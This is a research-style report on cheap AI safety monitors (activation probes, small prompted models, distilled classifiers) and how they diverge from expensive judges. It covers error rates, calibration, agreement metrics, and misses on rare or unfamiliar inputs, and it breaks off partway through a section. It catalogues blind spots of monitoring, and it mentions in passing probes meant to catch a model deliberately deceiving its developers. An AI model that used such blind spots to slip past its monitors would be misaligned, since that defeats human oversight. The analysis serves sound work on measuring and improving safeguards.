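# Where cheap monitors diverge from the expensive judges they approximate

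## Cheap monitors, expensive judges and how to compare them

Companies that run large AI models screen the text that passes through them and, increasingly, the actions the models take. They look for cases such as a user asking for help with a weapon, a model answering a question it should have refused, or an AI agent (a model that operates software on someone's behalf) taking a step nobody authorised. The best way to find these cases is to have a competent reviewer check everything: a subject expert, a trained moderator, or a frontier model that reads a written policy and reasons at length before giving a verdict. A model in this role is usually called a judge, and here "expensive judge" also covers human reviewers. No developer can afford to send everything to such a judge, so developers run a cheap monitor on all or most of the traffic instead. A cheap monitor is any low-cost classifier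 that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless.

The arrangement works as long as the monitor's verdicts match the judge's on the inputs that matter. Those are usually a tiny fraction of all inputs, and a monitor can be right about nearly every ordinary chat and still fail on the few dangerous ones.

### Why developers replace the judge

Developers use cheap monitors mainly because expensive judges take a lot of compute. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches. The judge is Safety Reasoner, an internal model that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a different monitoring system, which OpenAI set up in August 2026 for its riskiest work, adds about 20% to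 the compute of whatever it covers. The two figures cover different work, but they are closer than they look, because 16% of total compute is equivalent to adding about 19% to the rest.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give a higher upper estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, pointing out that monitoring every exchange with a second model about as capable as the first could double the cost. A reasoning model also adds delay, because the user waits while it thinks. OpenAI therefore sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background after the reply has started to appear, and it intervenes only if it finds a problem.

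OpenAI's other remedy is to run cheaper classifiers first. In biology and self-harm, small, fast models pick out the content that falls within the sensitive domain, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. OpenAI builds these models for high recall, meaning that they should catch nearly everything in the domain, even if much of what they catch is harmless. In this two-stage review, also called a cascade, the judge never reviews anything the first stage misses.

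### Three kinds of monitor

The probe is the kind of monitor that needs the least compute. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest version, a linear probe, averages the activations over the tokens, multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. The layer has 5,376 activations per token, so the probe has 5,377 parameters.

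A probe adds very little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works through the arithmetic for a probe that uses every layer of Gemma 3 27B. With 46 layers, 4,096 activations per layer, and one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe needs about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Oldfield and colleagues give a width of 5,376 for the same model, rather than 4,096. That width would raise the probe's total to about 495 thousand operations and lower the ratio to about 16,000, but the conclusion would be the same. At two operations per parameter, Gemma 3 27B itself uses about 54 billion operations per token, so the separate monitor would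 add about 15% to the computation and the probe less than 0.001%.

A probe, like any trained classifier, needs labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short attack prompts that security experts had curated and labelled, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and synthetic conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained their probe to reproduce the scores that a much larger classifier gave each exchange. Plain yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well.

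A second kind of monitor is a small language model, either prompted or fine-tuned. A prompted model receives the exchange with an instruction or a policy and returns a verdict. It needs no training labels, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt. A fine-tuned model is trained further on labelled examples. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a fixed policy, and the classifier has to infer the policy from them without ever seeing it. Changing the policy then means retraining, but the classifier costs little and often performs very well. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its open reasoning models, which cost more and work directly from a policy.

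Probes compare surprisingly well with prompted models. Oldfield and colleagues measured both on WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Their linear probe scored 86.86 and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored 86.63. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on the training portion of the same dataset, while gpt-4o-mini was not and its prompt had not been tuned much. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, while the probe they selected had an error of 2.64% and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

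Large models can be cheap monitors too, if they have already processed most of the text they need to assess. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The server still holds the processed conversation in memory, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few output tokens.

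The third kind is the distilled classifier, a small model (the student) trained to reproduce the verdicts of a larger one (the teacher). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete worked case. The teacher was Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, which labelled roughly 97,000 prompts in about eight hours on a modest graphics card. The team trained students ranging from a simple word-counting model to a language model with half a billion parameters. One type of student classifies a prompt in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with seconds for guard models of the teacher's size.

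Labels from a teacher model cost less than an expert's, but the student model also learns the teacher's mistakes. Llama Guard 3, for instance, tended to miss personal information, and the team had to correct the labels on 1,711 prompts by rule. The student also loses some of the teacher's ability, especially on kinds of harm with few examples.

These kinds overlap, since the Anthropic probe that learned from a larger classifier's scores is also a distilled monitor. Developers also combine them. Cunningham and colleagues measured compute overhead relative to their previous safeguards, which they set at 100. Running one small language model over every exchange had an overhead of 150. Screening everything with a probe and passing only the suspicious exchanges to a small language model had an overhead of 3.5.

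### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold a score must reach to trigger action. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones.

Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms on harmless questions that look like attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. This method fixes the number of alarms in advance but not the number of misses.

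Two rates describe a monitor's errors at a given threshold. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs the monitor lets through. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, gives the standard formula, which is misses divided by the sum of misses and correct detections. Recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs the monitor flags. The miss rate is calculated only from harmful inputs and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends directly on how common harm is.

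Accuracy and agreement do depend on it. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which a verdict is correct, and agreement is the share on which two verdicts match, whether or not they are correct. Both are calculated the same way, and people often use the words interchangeably, but *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to select model judges, stresses that consistency with another source of labels differs from correctness.

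Calibration means fitting a monitor's scores or its threshold to the judge, so that a given score corresponds to a known chance that the judge would flag the input. If the monitor scores a thousand exchanges at 0.9, the judge should flag about 900 of them. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is computed by sorting inputs into bands by score, taking the difference between the average score and the observed share of harmful inputs in each band, and averaging the differences, weighted by band size. Oldfield and colleagues found their more elaborate probes reasonably well calibrated by this measure.

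That result holds for the mix of inputs on which they measured it. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on a set in which half the inputs are harmful, then runs it on traffic in which one in a thousand is. If nothing else changes, a score of 0.9 now corresponds to about a 0.9% chance that the input is harmful. Most traffic is harmless and gets low scores, so the low bands also dominate the average error, and an error confined to the few high scores barely changes it.

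### Two gaps

A monitor can disagree with its judge, and the judge itself can be wrong. Most published figures measure only one of these problems, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor based on self-assessment by the model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations flagged by the judge, a stronger prompted classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It is encouraging that the monitor missed a smaller share of the conversations where the stakes were higher. But both percentages are measured against the judge's flags, so they don't count harmful conversations that both the monitor and the judge missed.

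Expensive judges can themselves be wrong often. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which each model applied several policies at once to the same text. Two of the models, Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking (then a leading general model), are judges that a cheap monitor would copy. They matched the reference labels on 52.2% and 43.2% of inputs, respectively. An input counted as correct only if the model got every policy right, so accuracy on individual policies could be much higher. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a judge that was right 88% of the time on each would score about 53%.

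Weaker judges do far worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four automated judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 model responses. Three general-purpose models with a few billion parameters each, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4%, though about one in six of its flags was wrong. Frontier models are much stronger than the three general-purpose models, so these figures do not carry over to them. But the results show that a model used as a judge can miss most harmful responses, so a developer should measure a judge's accuracy before distilling it.

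Cruz Filho and colleagues did not use their teacher to label the test set, because its labels would have measured only agreement with the teacher. On independent labels, the teacher missed 26.4% of the harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters, missed 22.9%, but it raised false alarms on 10.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%. The student therefore caught some harmful prompts that the teacher missed, and a comparison with the teacher alone would have counted these as false alarms.

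The independent labels were also approximate, because the team produced them by translating the categories of existing benchmarks into its own and did not check the translation against human judgement. Human reviewers miss things too, so in practice "truth" means the best label available.

### A million exchanges

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 exchanges. The expensive judge would label 1,000 of them harmful if it were run on them all. The cheap monitor flags 10,000, including 900 of the 1,000 that the judge would label harmful.

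| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Monitor clears | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 cases that the judge flags, a miss rate of 10%. It also flags 9,100 of the 999,000 cases that the judge does not, a false-alarm rate of 0.91%. These figures are invented but realistic. A monitor with the rates that Zhang and colleagues report would catch 780 of the 1,000 and raise about 9,990 false alarms.

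The table does not show the second gap. Suppose the judge correctly flagged 1,000 harmful exchanges but overlooked another 250, and the monitor clears those 250 too because it learned from the judge. The monitor has then missed 350 of 1,250 harmful exchanges, or 28%, and comparing it with the judge could not reveal that rate.

The monitor and the judge disagree on 9,200 exchanges (9,100 false alarms and 100 misses), so they agree on 99.08%. A monitor that never flagged anything would disagree with the judge only on the 1,000 harmful exchanges, and would agree on 99.9%. It would therefore score higher on agreement than the monitor that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges.

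The same thing happens in reverse when most test inputs are harmful. Cruz Filho and colleagues used 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. Their teacher's yes-or-no verdicts were right on 75.6% of these, while a program that flagged everything would have been right on 90.6%.

Researchers have long known of this problem and often correct agreement for chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives Cohen's kappa as (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both parties gave their verdicts independently, each at its own usual rate. In the example, Pₑ is 0.98902, so observed agreement can exceed chance by at most about 0.011, and kappa is 0.16. By the usual reading, in which 0.6 to 0.8 is moderate and above 0.8 is strong, that is very weak agreement. The silent monitor's kappa is exactly zero, so kappa at least ranks these two monitors correctly.

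It fails on a third. Imagine a cautious monitor that flags only 600 exchanges, all of them harmful, and misses the other 400.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 9,100 | 10% | 99.08% | 0.16 | 0.945 |
| Cautious | 400 | 0 | 40% | 99.96% | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| Silent | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 99.90% | 0 | 0.500 |

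The cautious monitor misses four times as much harm, yet it has by far the best kappa because most of the disagreements are false alarms and it raises none. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures for a related reason. When one label dominates, the corrected figures can collapse even though the judges nearly always agree. Reporting both is sensible, but in this example the cautious monitor scores better on both than the monitor that finds more harm.

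Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs correctly cleared, ranks the three correctly. But it gives equal weight to a one-point change in the miss rate, which is 10 harmful exchanges here, and a one-point change in the false-alarm rate, which is 9,990 harmless ones. A developer who cares about misses should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

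Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, also depends on how rare harm is. In the example it is 9%. *PreAct-Bench* gives a formula for converting precision from one mix of inputs to another. If a share π of traffic is harmful, recall is r and the false-alarm rate is f, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). On the test set of Cruz Filho and colleagues, 99.3% of the teacher's flags were correct. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, but with harm in one exchange out of a thousand, precision would be about 1.5%. The figure on real traffic with that little harm would probably be higher, because the harmless prompts in the test lean towards ones that look alarming.

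Summary scores that ignore the threshold don't show this at all. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-attack 87.9% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of the traffic and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the rate in the running example, its estimated precision falls to 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one. The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless traffic. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks.

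The judge can identify false alarms by reviewing what the monitor flagged. In the example, labeling all 10,000 flagged exchanges would give the monitor's exact precision but leave its miss rate unknown. The 100 misses are among the 990,000 exchanges the monitor cleared, or one in every 9,900. If the judge read 1,000 cleared exchanges at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding no misses.

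## Rare inputs and what a distilled classifier loses

In the running example, the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. Those misses could be spread evenly across every kind of harm or concentrated in a few. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 exchanges involve one unusual type of fraud. A monitor that misses all 50, and 50 of the other 950, still has an overall miss rate of 10%, but its miss rate is 100% on the unusual fraud and about 5% on the other harmful exchanges.

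Here "rare" inputs are those that appear only a few times in the classifier's training data. Inputs that resemble nothing in the training data are a separate problem.

### Why errors might gather in rare cases

The usual argument starts from the way developers train classifiers. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels, averaged over all the training examples. The average hides a lot. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, write the average error of a classifier h as

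E(h) = Σ P(g) · err(h, g)

where g runs over the subgroups in the data, P(g) is the share of the data in subgroup g, and err(h, g) is the error rate within it.

A rare subgroup can therefore add very little to the average error, which is the second premise. If a kind of harm makes up 1% of the training examples, getting every one of them wrong adds only one percentage point. Getting all 50 fraud cases in a million exchanges wrong adds only 0.005 points.

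The third premise is that a small network has less capacity, meaning that its parameters can represent fewer patterns at once. A large network can fit the common patterns and the exceptions too, but a small one has to leave some out, and leaving out the rare cases raises the average loss least.

The first two premises are almost matters of arithmetic, but they only show that training does little to correct rare errors. A rare kind of harm with distinctive vocabulary might still be easy to learn from a few examples. Whether small models lose accuracy on rare cases is an empirical question, which researchers first studied in image classifiers.

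### How closely a student matches its teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student learns from the teacher's predictions. The teacher gives each possible label a probability, and the student's loss on an example, in the version Lukasik and colleagues use, is

(1 − α) · ℓ(original label) + α · Σ p(label) · ℓ(label)

Here ℓ is the student's loss if a given label is the right one, p is the teacher's probability for that label, and the sum is over all labels. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the original label. Developers often soften the teacher's probabilities first by dividing its raw scores by a "temperature", which gives the less likely labels more weight. An 80% chance that a picture shows a wolf and a 15% chance that it shows a dog give the student more information than the label "wolf" alone.

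A student that learned this perfectly would make exactly the same mistakes as its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely students agree with their teachers, which they called fidelity and measured separately from accuracy. In one experiment, the teacher combined five image networks, the student was a single network of the same design, and the task was to classify small pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They tried many ways of altering the training images or adding new ones, and the best produced 86% agreement on test images.

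Even that figure flatters distillation. Students that had learned from a completely different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well, presumably because all the networks get the easy pictures right. (With 100 possible labels there is also more room to disagree than with two, so the 86% does not carry over to a yes-or-no monitor.)

Stanton and colleagues also gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a student with its teacher's weights would have matched it perfectly. The students still fell short, even on the images they trained on. In one test, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. It came close to 100% only when the team started the student's weights more than a third of the way towards the teacher's final ones. The team concluded that the training procedure fails to find a matching solution even when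 one exists. They also found that enlarging the student hardly changed how closely it matched a combined teacher.

This weakens the third premise, because it means a student can disagree with its teacher for reasons unrelated to size. It doesn't refute the premise, since average agreement doesn't show which inputs the two disagree on.

Later work gives a slightly more favourable picture. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on fractions of their teachers' data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a network trained on ordinary labels reached 35% accuracy, and distillation added about 25 points. With all the data, it added only 2. The students that gained most also tended to agree most with their teachers, though none matched them fully. A good teacher might therefore help most where examples are few, but this experiment made every class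 scarce, which is different from having one rare class among many common ones.

For language models, the link between accuracy and fidelity looks weaker. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied student models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the average performance of the smaller students by up to 10%. On mathematics problems, however, a student's performance did not correlate significantly with how often it agreed with its teacher. A developer can't infer from a monitor's high accuracy that it applies the judge's policy.

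### Which inputs suffer

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for the inputs most affected by shrinking a network. They used pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero, and trained 30 networks at each pruning level to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between training runs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%.

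The changes within individual classes were much less even. At 30% pruning, accuracy in 68 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. About 50 classes would pass the significance threshold by chance, so that count is weak evidence of a real effect, but the counts of 170 at 50% pruning and 637 at 90% are far too large to be chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

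Hooker and colleagues then picked out the images for which the pruned and unpruned networks' most common predictions differed. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. The unpruned networks got about 40% of these images right, compared with 77% overall. In a study, 85 participants judged that the official label was wrong, or impossible to determine from the picture, for 20% of these images and 9% of the others. About 44% of these images involved fine distinctions, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

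The team also found that uncommon attributes were over-represented among the affected images, and took this as a sign that large networks use much of their capacity for unusual cases. That supports the third premise, but rarity and ambiguity are hard to separate here. A pruned network that changes its answer on a mislabelled image hasn't necessarily lost anything, and the same is true of a monitor that disagrees with its judge on an exchange that experts would dispute.

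Lukasik and colleagues tested the effect of distillation by comparing each distilled student with an identical network trained on the original labels. In one ImageNet experiment, where teacher and student had the same architecture, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. In all six pairings of teacher and student they tried, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. The drop had no clear relation to the difference in size between teacher and student.

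To study rarity, they made "long-tailed" versions of the CIFAR sets, in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The table gives accuracy in percent. The teacher and student have the same architecture. "Worst classes" means the ten worst, except for CIFAR-10, where it means the single worst.

| Dataset | Average, original labels | Average, distilled | Worst classes, original labels | Worst classes, distilled |
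|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 60.3 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.4 | 76.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Distillation hurt the worst classes in the two cases where the network already misclassified most of their examples. Rarity alone does not predict this harm, since in long-tailed CIFAR-10 the worst class improved more than the average did.

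### Inherited errors

Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to the teacher. Using long-tailed CIFAR-100, they sorted the 100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and computed its average margin in each group. The margin is the probability the teacher gave the right label minus the highest probability it gave a wrong one, so a strongly negative margin means the teacher was confident and wrong. The average margin was negative in five of the ten groups, and in those groups the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher, having picked up the teacher's errors and added some of its own.

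The loss formula shows how this happens. Suppose a harmful exchange is correctly labelled, but the teacher gives it only a 10% chance of being harmful. The student minimises its loss on that example by predicting a chance of (1 − α) + 0.1α, which is 55% when α is 0.5, still above 50%, but only 19% when α is 0.9. A developer who has no labels except the judge's has to set α to 1, and the student then learns the teacher's 10% estimate and applies it to similar exchanges.

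The proposed remedy is to rely less on the teacher for classes where it is unreliable. Each class gets its own α, based on how much more probability the teacher gives the right label than an average wrong one on held-out examples. If the difference is negative, α is zero. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2% and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%.

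The standard training objective is the average loss over examples. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) used two alternatives. Their balanced objective averages the loss over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, and their robust objective is the loss of the worst-performing class. To minimise the robust objective, their algorithm gives each class a weight. After each round of training, it measures the student's loss on held-out examples of each class and increases the weights of the classes with high losses for the next round. The team tried every combination of objectives for the teacher and the student.

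On long-tailed CIFAR-10, standard distillation gave 36.7% accuracy on the worst class and 69.5% on average across classes. Using a balanced teacher with a robust student raised these to 75.6% and 80.8%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, using a standard teacher with a robust student raised worst-class accuracy from 4.2% to 17.8% but lowered the average from 59.7% to 47.8%.

The two studies found opposite effects from standard distillation. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that it cut accuracy on the worst class from 57.3% to 36.7%, while Lukasik and colleagues found an improvement. Wang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's predictions without the original labels, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a monitor distilled from a judge is more likely to lose accuracy in this way, because it usually has no original labels to train on.

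More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues got both of their improved results using the teacher's labels on the held-out examples, and true labels did not always do better. Their theoretical analysis suggests that a teacher can be useful even if it does poorly on the worst class, as long as its probabilities are accurate within each class, which rules out a teacher that is confidently wrong.

Both remedies also require a class label for each example. If the labels only distinguish harmful from harmless, a robust objective can preserve performance on harmful inputs as a whole while the classifier still does poorly on one rare kind of harm. To prevent this, the developer has to name that kind in advance and label examples of it.

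### A distilled safety classifier, category by category

The distillation study by Cruz Filho and colleagues lets us test the argument on safety classifiers. Their teacher model, Llama Guard 3, sorted the training prompts into seven harm categories or marked them safe. About 68% were safe, and self-harm was the rarest category, with roughly 1,300 of the 97,000. The team scored every model on the 6,361 independently labelled test prompts.

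One experiment bears on the first two premises. When training its neural students, the team multiplied the loss on examples of each category by the square root of the ratio of other examples to examples of that category, up to a limit of 12. The multiplier for self-harm was about 8.6. When the team removed this weighting from a network with about 4 million parameters, the network's F1 score on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of all harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. It also raised fewer false alarms, because it labeled more prompts of every kind as safe. The result comes from a single training run on a weak student, but the drop is too large to be noise. Training on the unweighted average loss does make the student miss more rare harms, and a simple weight corrects much of the problem.

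The third premise has less support. The students were between 16 and about 2,000 times smaller than the teacher. On 3,000 prompts with adversarial wording, the teacher's F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.588. Students with 500 million, 66 million and 22 million parameters, the last about 360 times smaller than the teacher, scored 0.568, 0.618 and 0.596, all within the margin of error of the teacher's score. The two networks with about 4 million parameters scored 0.502 and 0.477. Their smaller size may not be the cause of this drop, since they started from random values, while the larger three were built on models already trained on large amounts of text.

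Cruz Filho and colleagues also report fewer false alarms on harmless prompts, but this was true of only one student. That student, which has half a billion parameters and is built on the open model Qwen2.5, flagged 23 of 600 harmless prompts. The teacher flagged 29, a difference within the margin of error. The other students all flagged more than the teacher, and the worst flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

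The F1 scores for each category come from a smaller set of 1,176 harmful prompts.

| Category | Test prompts | Teacher (8 billion parameters) | Qwen student (0.5 billion) | DistilBERT student (66 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
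| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

The Qwen student lost more on self-harm, the rarest category, than on any other (0.142). DistilBERT, which is nearly eight times smaller, lost only 0.013 there, its smallest loss in any category. With 100 test prompts these figures are imprecise, but they do not suggest that shrinking a model reduces performance most on the rarest category.

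On the full benchmark, every model, including the teacher, had an F1 score of about 0.20 on harmful advice and caught only about 14% of the examples. The models labeled most of the missed examples either as safe, because the advice doesn't look harmful on its own, or as illicit acts. Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that a failure shared by models of such different sizes must come from the definition of the category, which they had widened beyond the public standard's "specialized advice" to include other harm delivered as advice.

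That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because all the students learned from the same teacher's labels and inherited errors would also make them fail together. The teacher labelled prompts using its own list of hazards, which the team then converted into the seven categories, so its labels probably included few examples of the wider definition. Under either explanation, a larger student would not have helped. Harmful advice that both student and teacher miss corresponds to the 250 exchanges in the running example that both the monitor and the judge miss.

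The study therefore supports a narrower version of the argument. A distilled classifier performs worse on rare harms when training ignores their rarity, but after reweighting, the worst failures were in categories where the teacher was also weak.

### Subgroup errors in other language models

Few studies of distilled language models report errors by subgroup, and most that do cover tasks other than safety. The clearest warning comes from *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), which describes a model that checks whether an AI tutor has identified a student's mistake and answers "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Distillation raised the model's F1 score from 84% to 96%, but the share of "to some extent" cases labelled "yes" also rose, from 50.0% to 65.1%. The F1 score could not reflect this because it counted those two answers as the same. A similar loss on borderline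 exchanges could go unnoticed in a yes-or-no safety monitor.

A high score can also come from ignoring a rare class. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) covers students with under a billion parameters that label texts by urgency, among other things. One student scored 72.4% on urgency, above its teacher's 67.7%, but it labeled most items "evergreen", and giving every item that label would have scored about 74%. None of the small models reliably detected "breaking" items. The test had only six of these, so even a model that caught them all could plausibly have a true miss rate of up to 39%.

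Other results go against the argument. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares smaller versions of a speech-recognition model across demographic groups. Distillation narrowed the relative gaps between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons and widened them in 4. Error rates rose for every group, but proportionally less for the group with the highest error rate. Pruning, by contrast, concentrated the damage on groups already badly served, so the pruning results of Hooker and colleagues may not carry over to distilled monitors.

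Students don't always copy a teacher's bad output, either. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025), translation students did better on the 10,000 examples where the teacher was least confident, probably because they departed from its output, which was often poor or invented. The students still had a stronger tendency to hallucinate than one would hope from that result. A teacher's errors can evidently affect how a student behaves on other inputs.

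### Probes trained on a few positive examples

Developers may have only a handful of real examples of the rarest and most serious behaviour, such as a model deliberately deceiving them. They could train a monitor on these and equally few harmless examples, or use the thousands of harmless ones available. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compared these approaches for probes that detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each.

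*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports results for the same comparison, averaged over the five best probes. With one to ten positives, using many negatives raised recall by 9.3 percentage points on a set of spam emails and by 3.4 points on MASK, a test of honesty. AUROC rose by about 0.05 on both. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain nearly vanished, though recall on MASK still rose by 4.1 points. Perhaps many negatives help because the probe learns from them which differences in activations are ordinary variation.

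This doesn't contradict the self-harm result, where a student trained mostly on other examples did badly until the team gave the rare category more weight. The probe experiment varied how many negatives to include, while the self-harm experiment varied how much each positive counted. A developer can keep all the negatives and still give the positives extra weight.

Another option is to generate more positives with a language model. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that this could help about as much as doubling the number of real examples, although generating too many made the probes worse. Probes on larger models also needed fewer positives. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations. This made probes significantly more accurate, and the researchers expected it to help most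 when data are scarce.

A probe also needs more examples when the behaviour it detects is more varied. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that when the training set was cut from 590 examples to 80, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies lost only a few hundredths of AUROC. Probes for whether the model had followed its instructions lost up to 0.21. The paper attributes the difference to how many kinds of case the examples have to cover, not to how hard each kind is. A probe trained on ten examples of one deceptive tactic may detect that tactic but miss others.

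Spam and scripted dishonesty are much easier to collect than real misconduct by a capable model, so these results are only a rough guide to how well such probes would work in deployment. The benefit of extra negatives also depended on the test inputs resembling the training data. On spam text messages, using many negatives lowered the email-spam probes' recall by 3.1 points with one to ten positives and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150.

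## Inputs unlike the training data

Unfamiliar inputs have a form that the training data lacks, such as a document hundreds of times longer than any training example. A developer can't give them more weight in training, as they could with the few examples of a rare input, because there are no examples to reweight. Unfamiliar inputs can still be common once the monitor is deployed. If a developer trains a monitor on short prompts and then runs it in a coding product where users paste in whole codebases, much of the traffic will be unfamiliar.

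The fullest evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study in which Kramár and colleagues tested cyberattack probes on several kinds of input unlike the training data.

### The data behind the Gemini probes

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, whose harmful purpose emerges gradually. These counts presumably include the harmless security questions. "Short" means under 10,000 tokens, and the set contained no long examples.

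The validation set contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding. The team used it to choose each probe's threshold and to pick the best of 100 training runs, each starting from different random weights.

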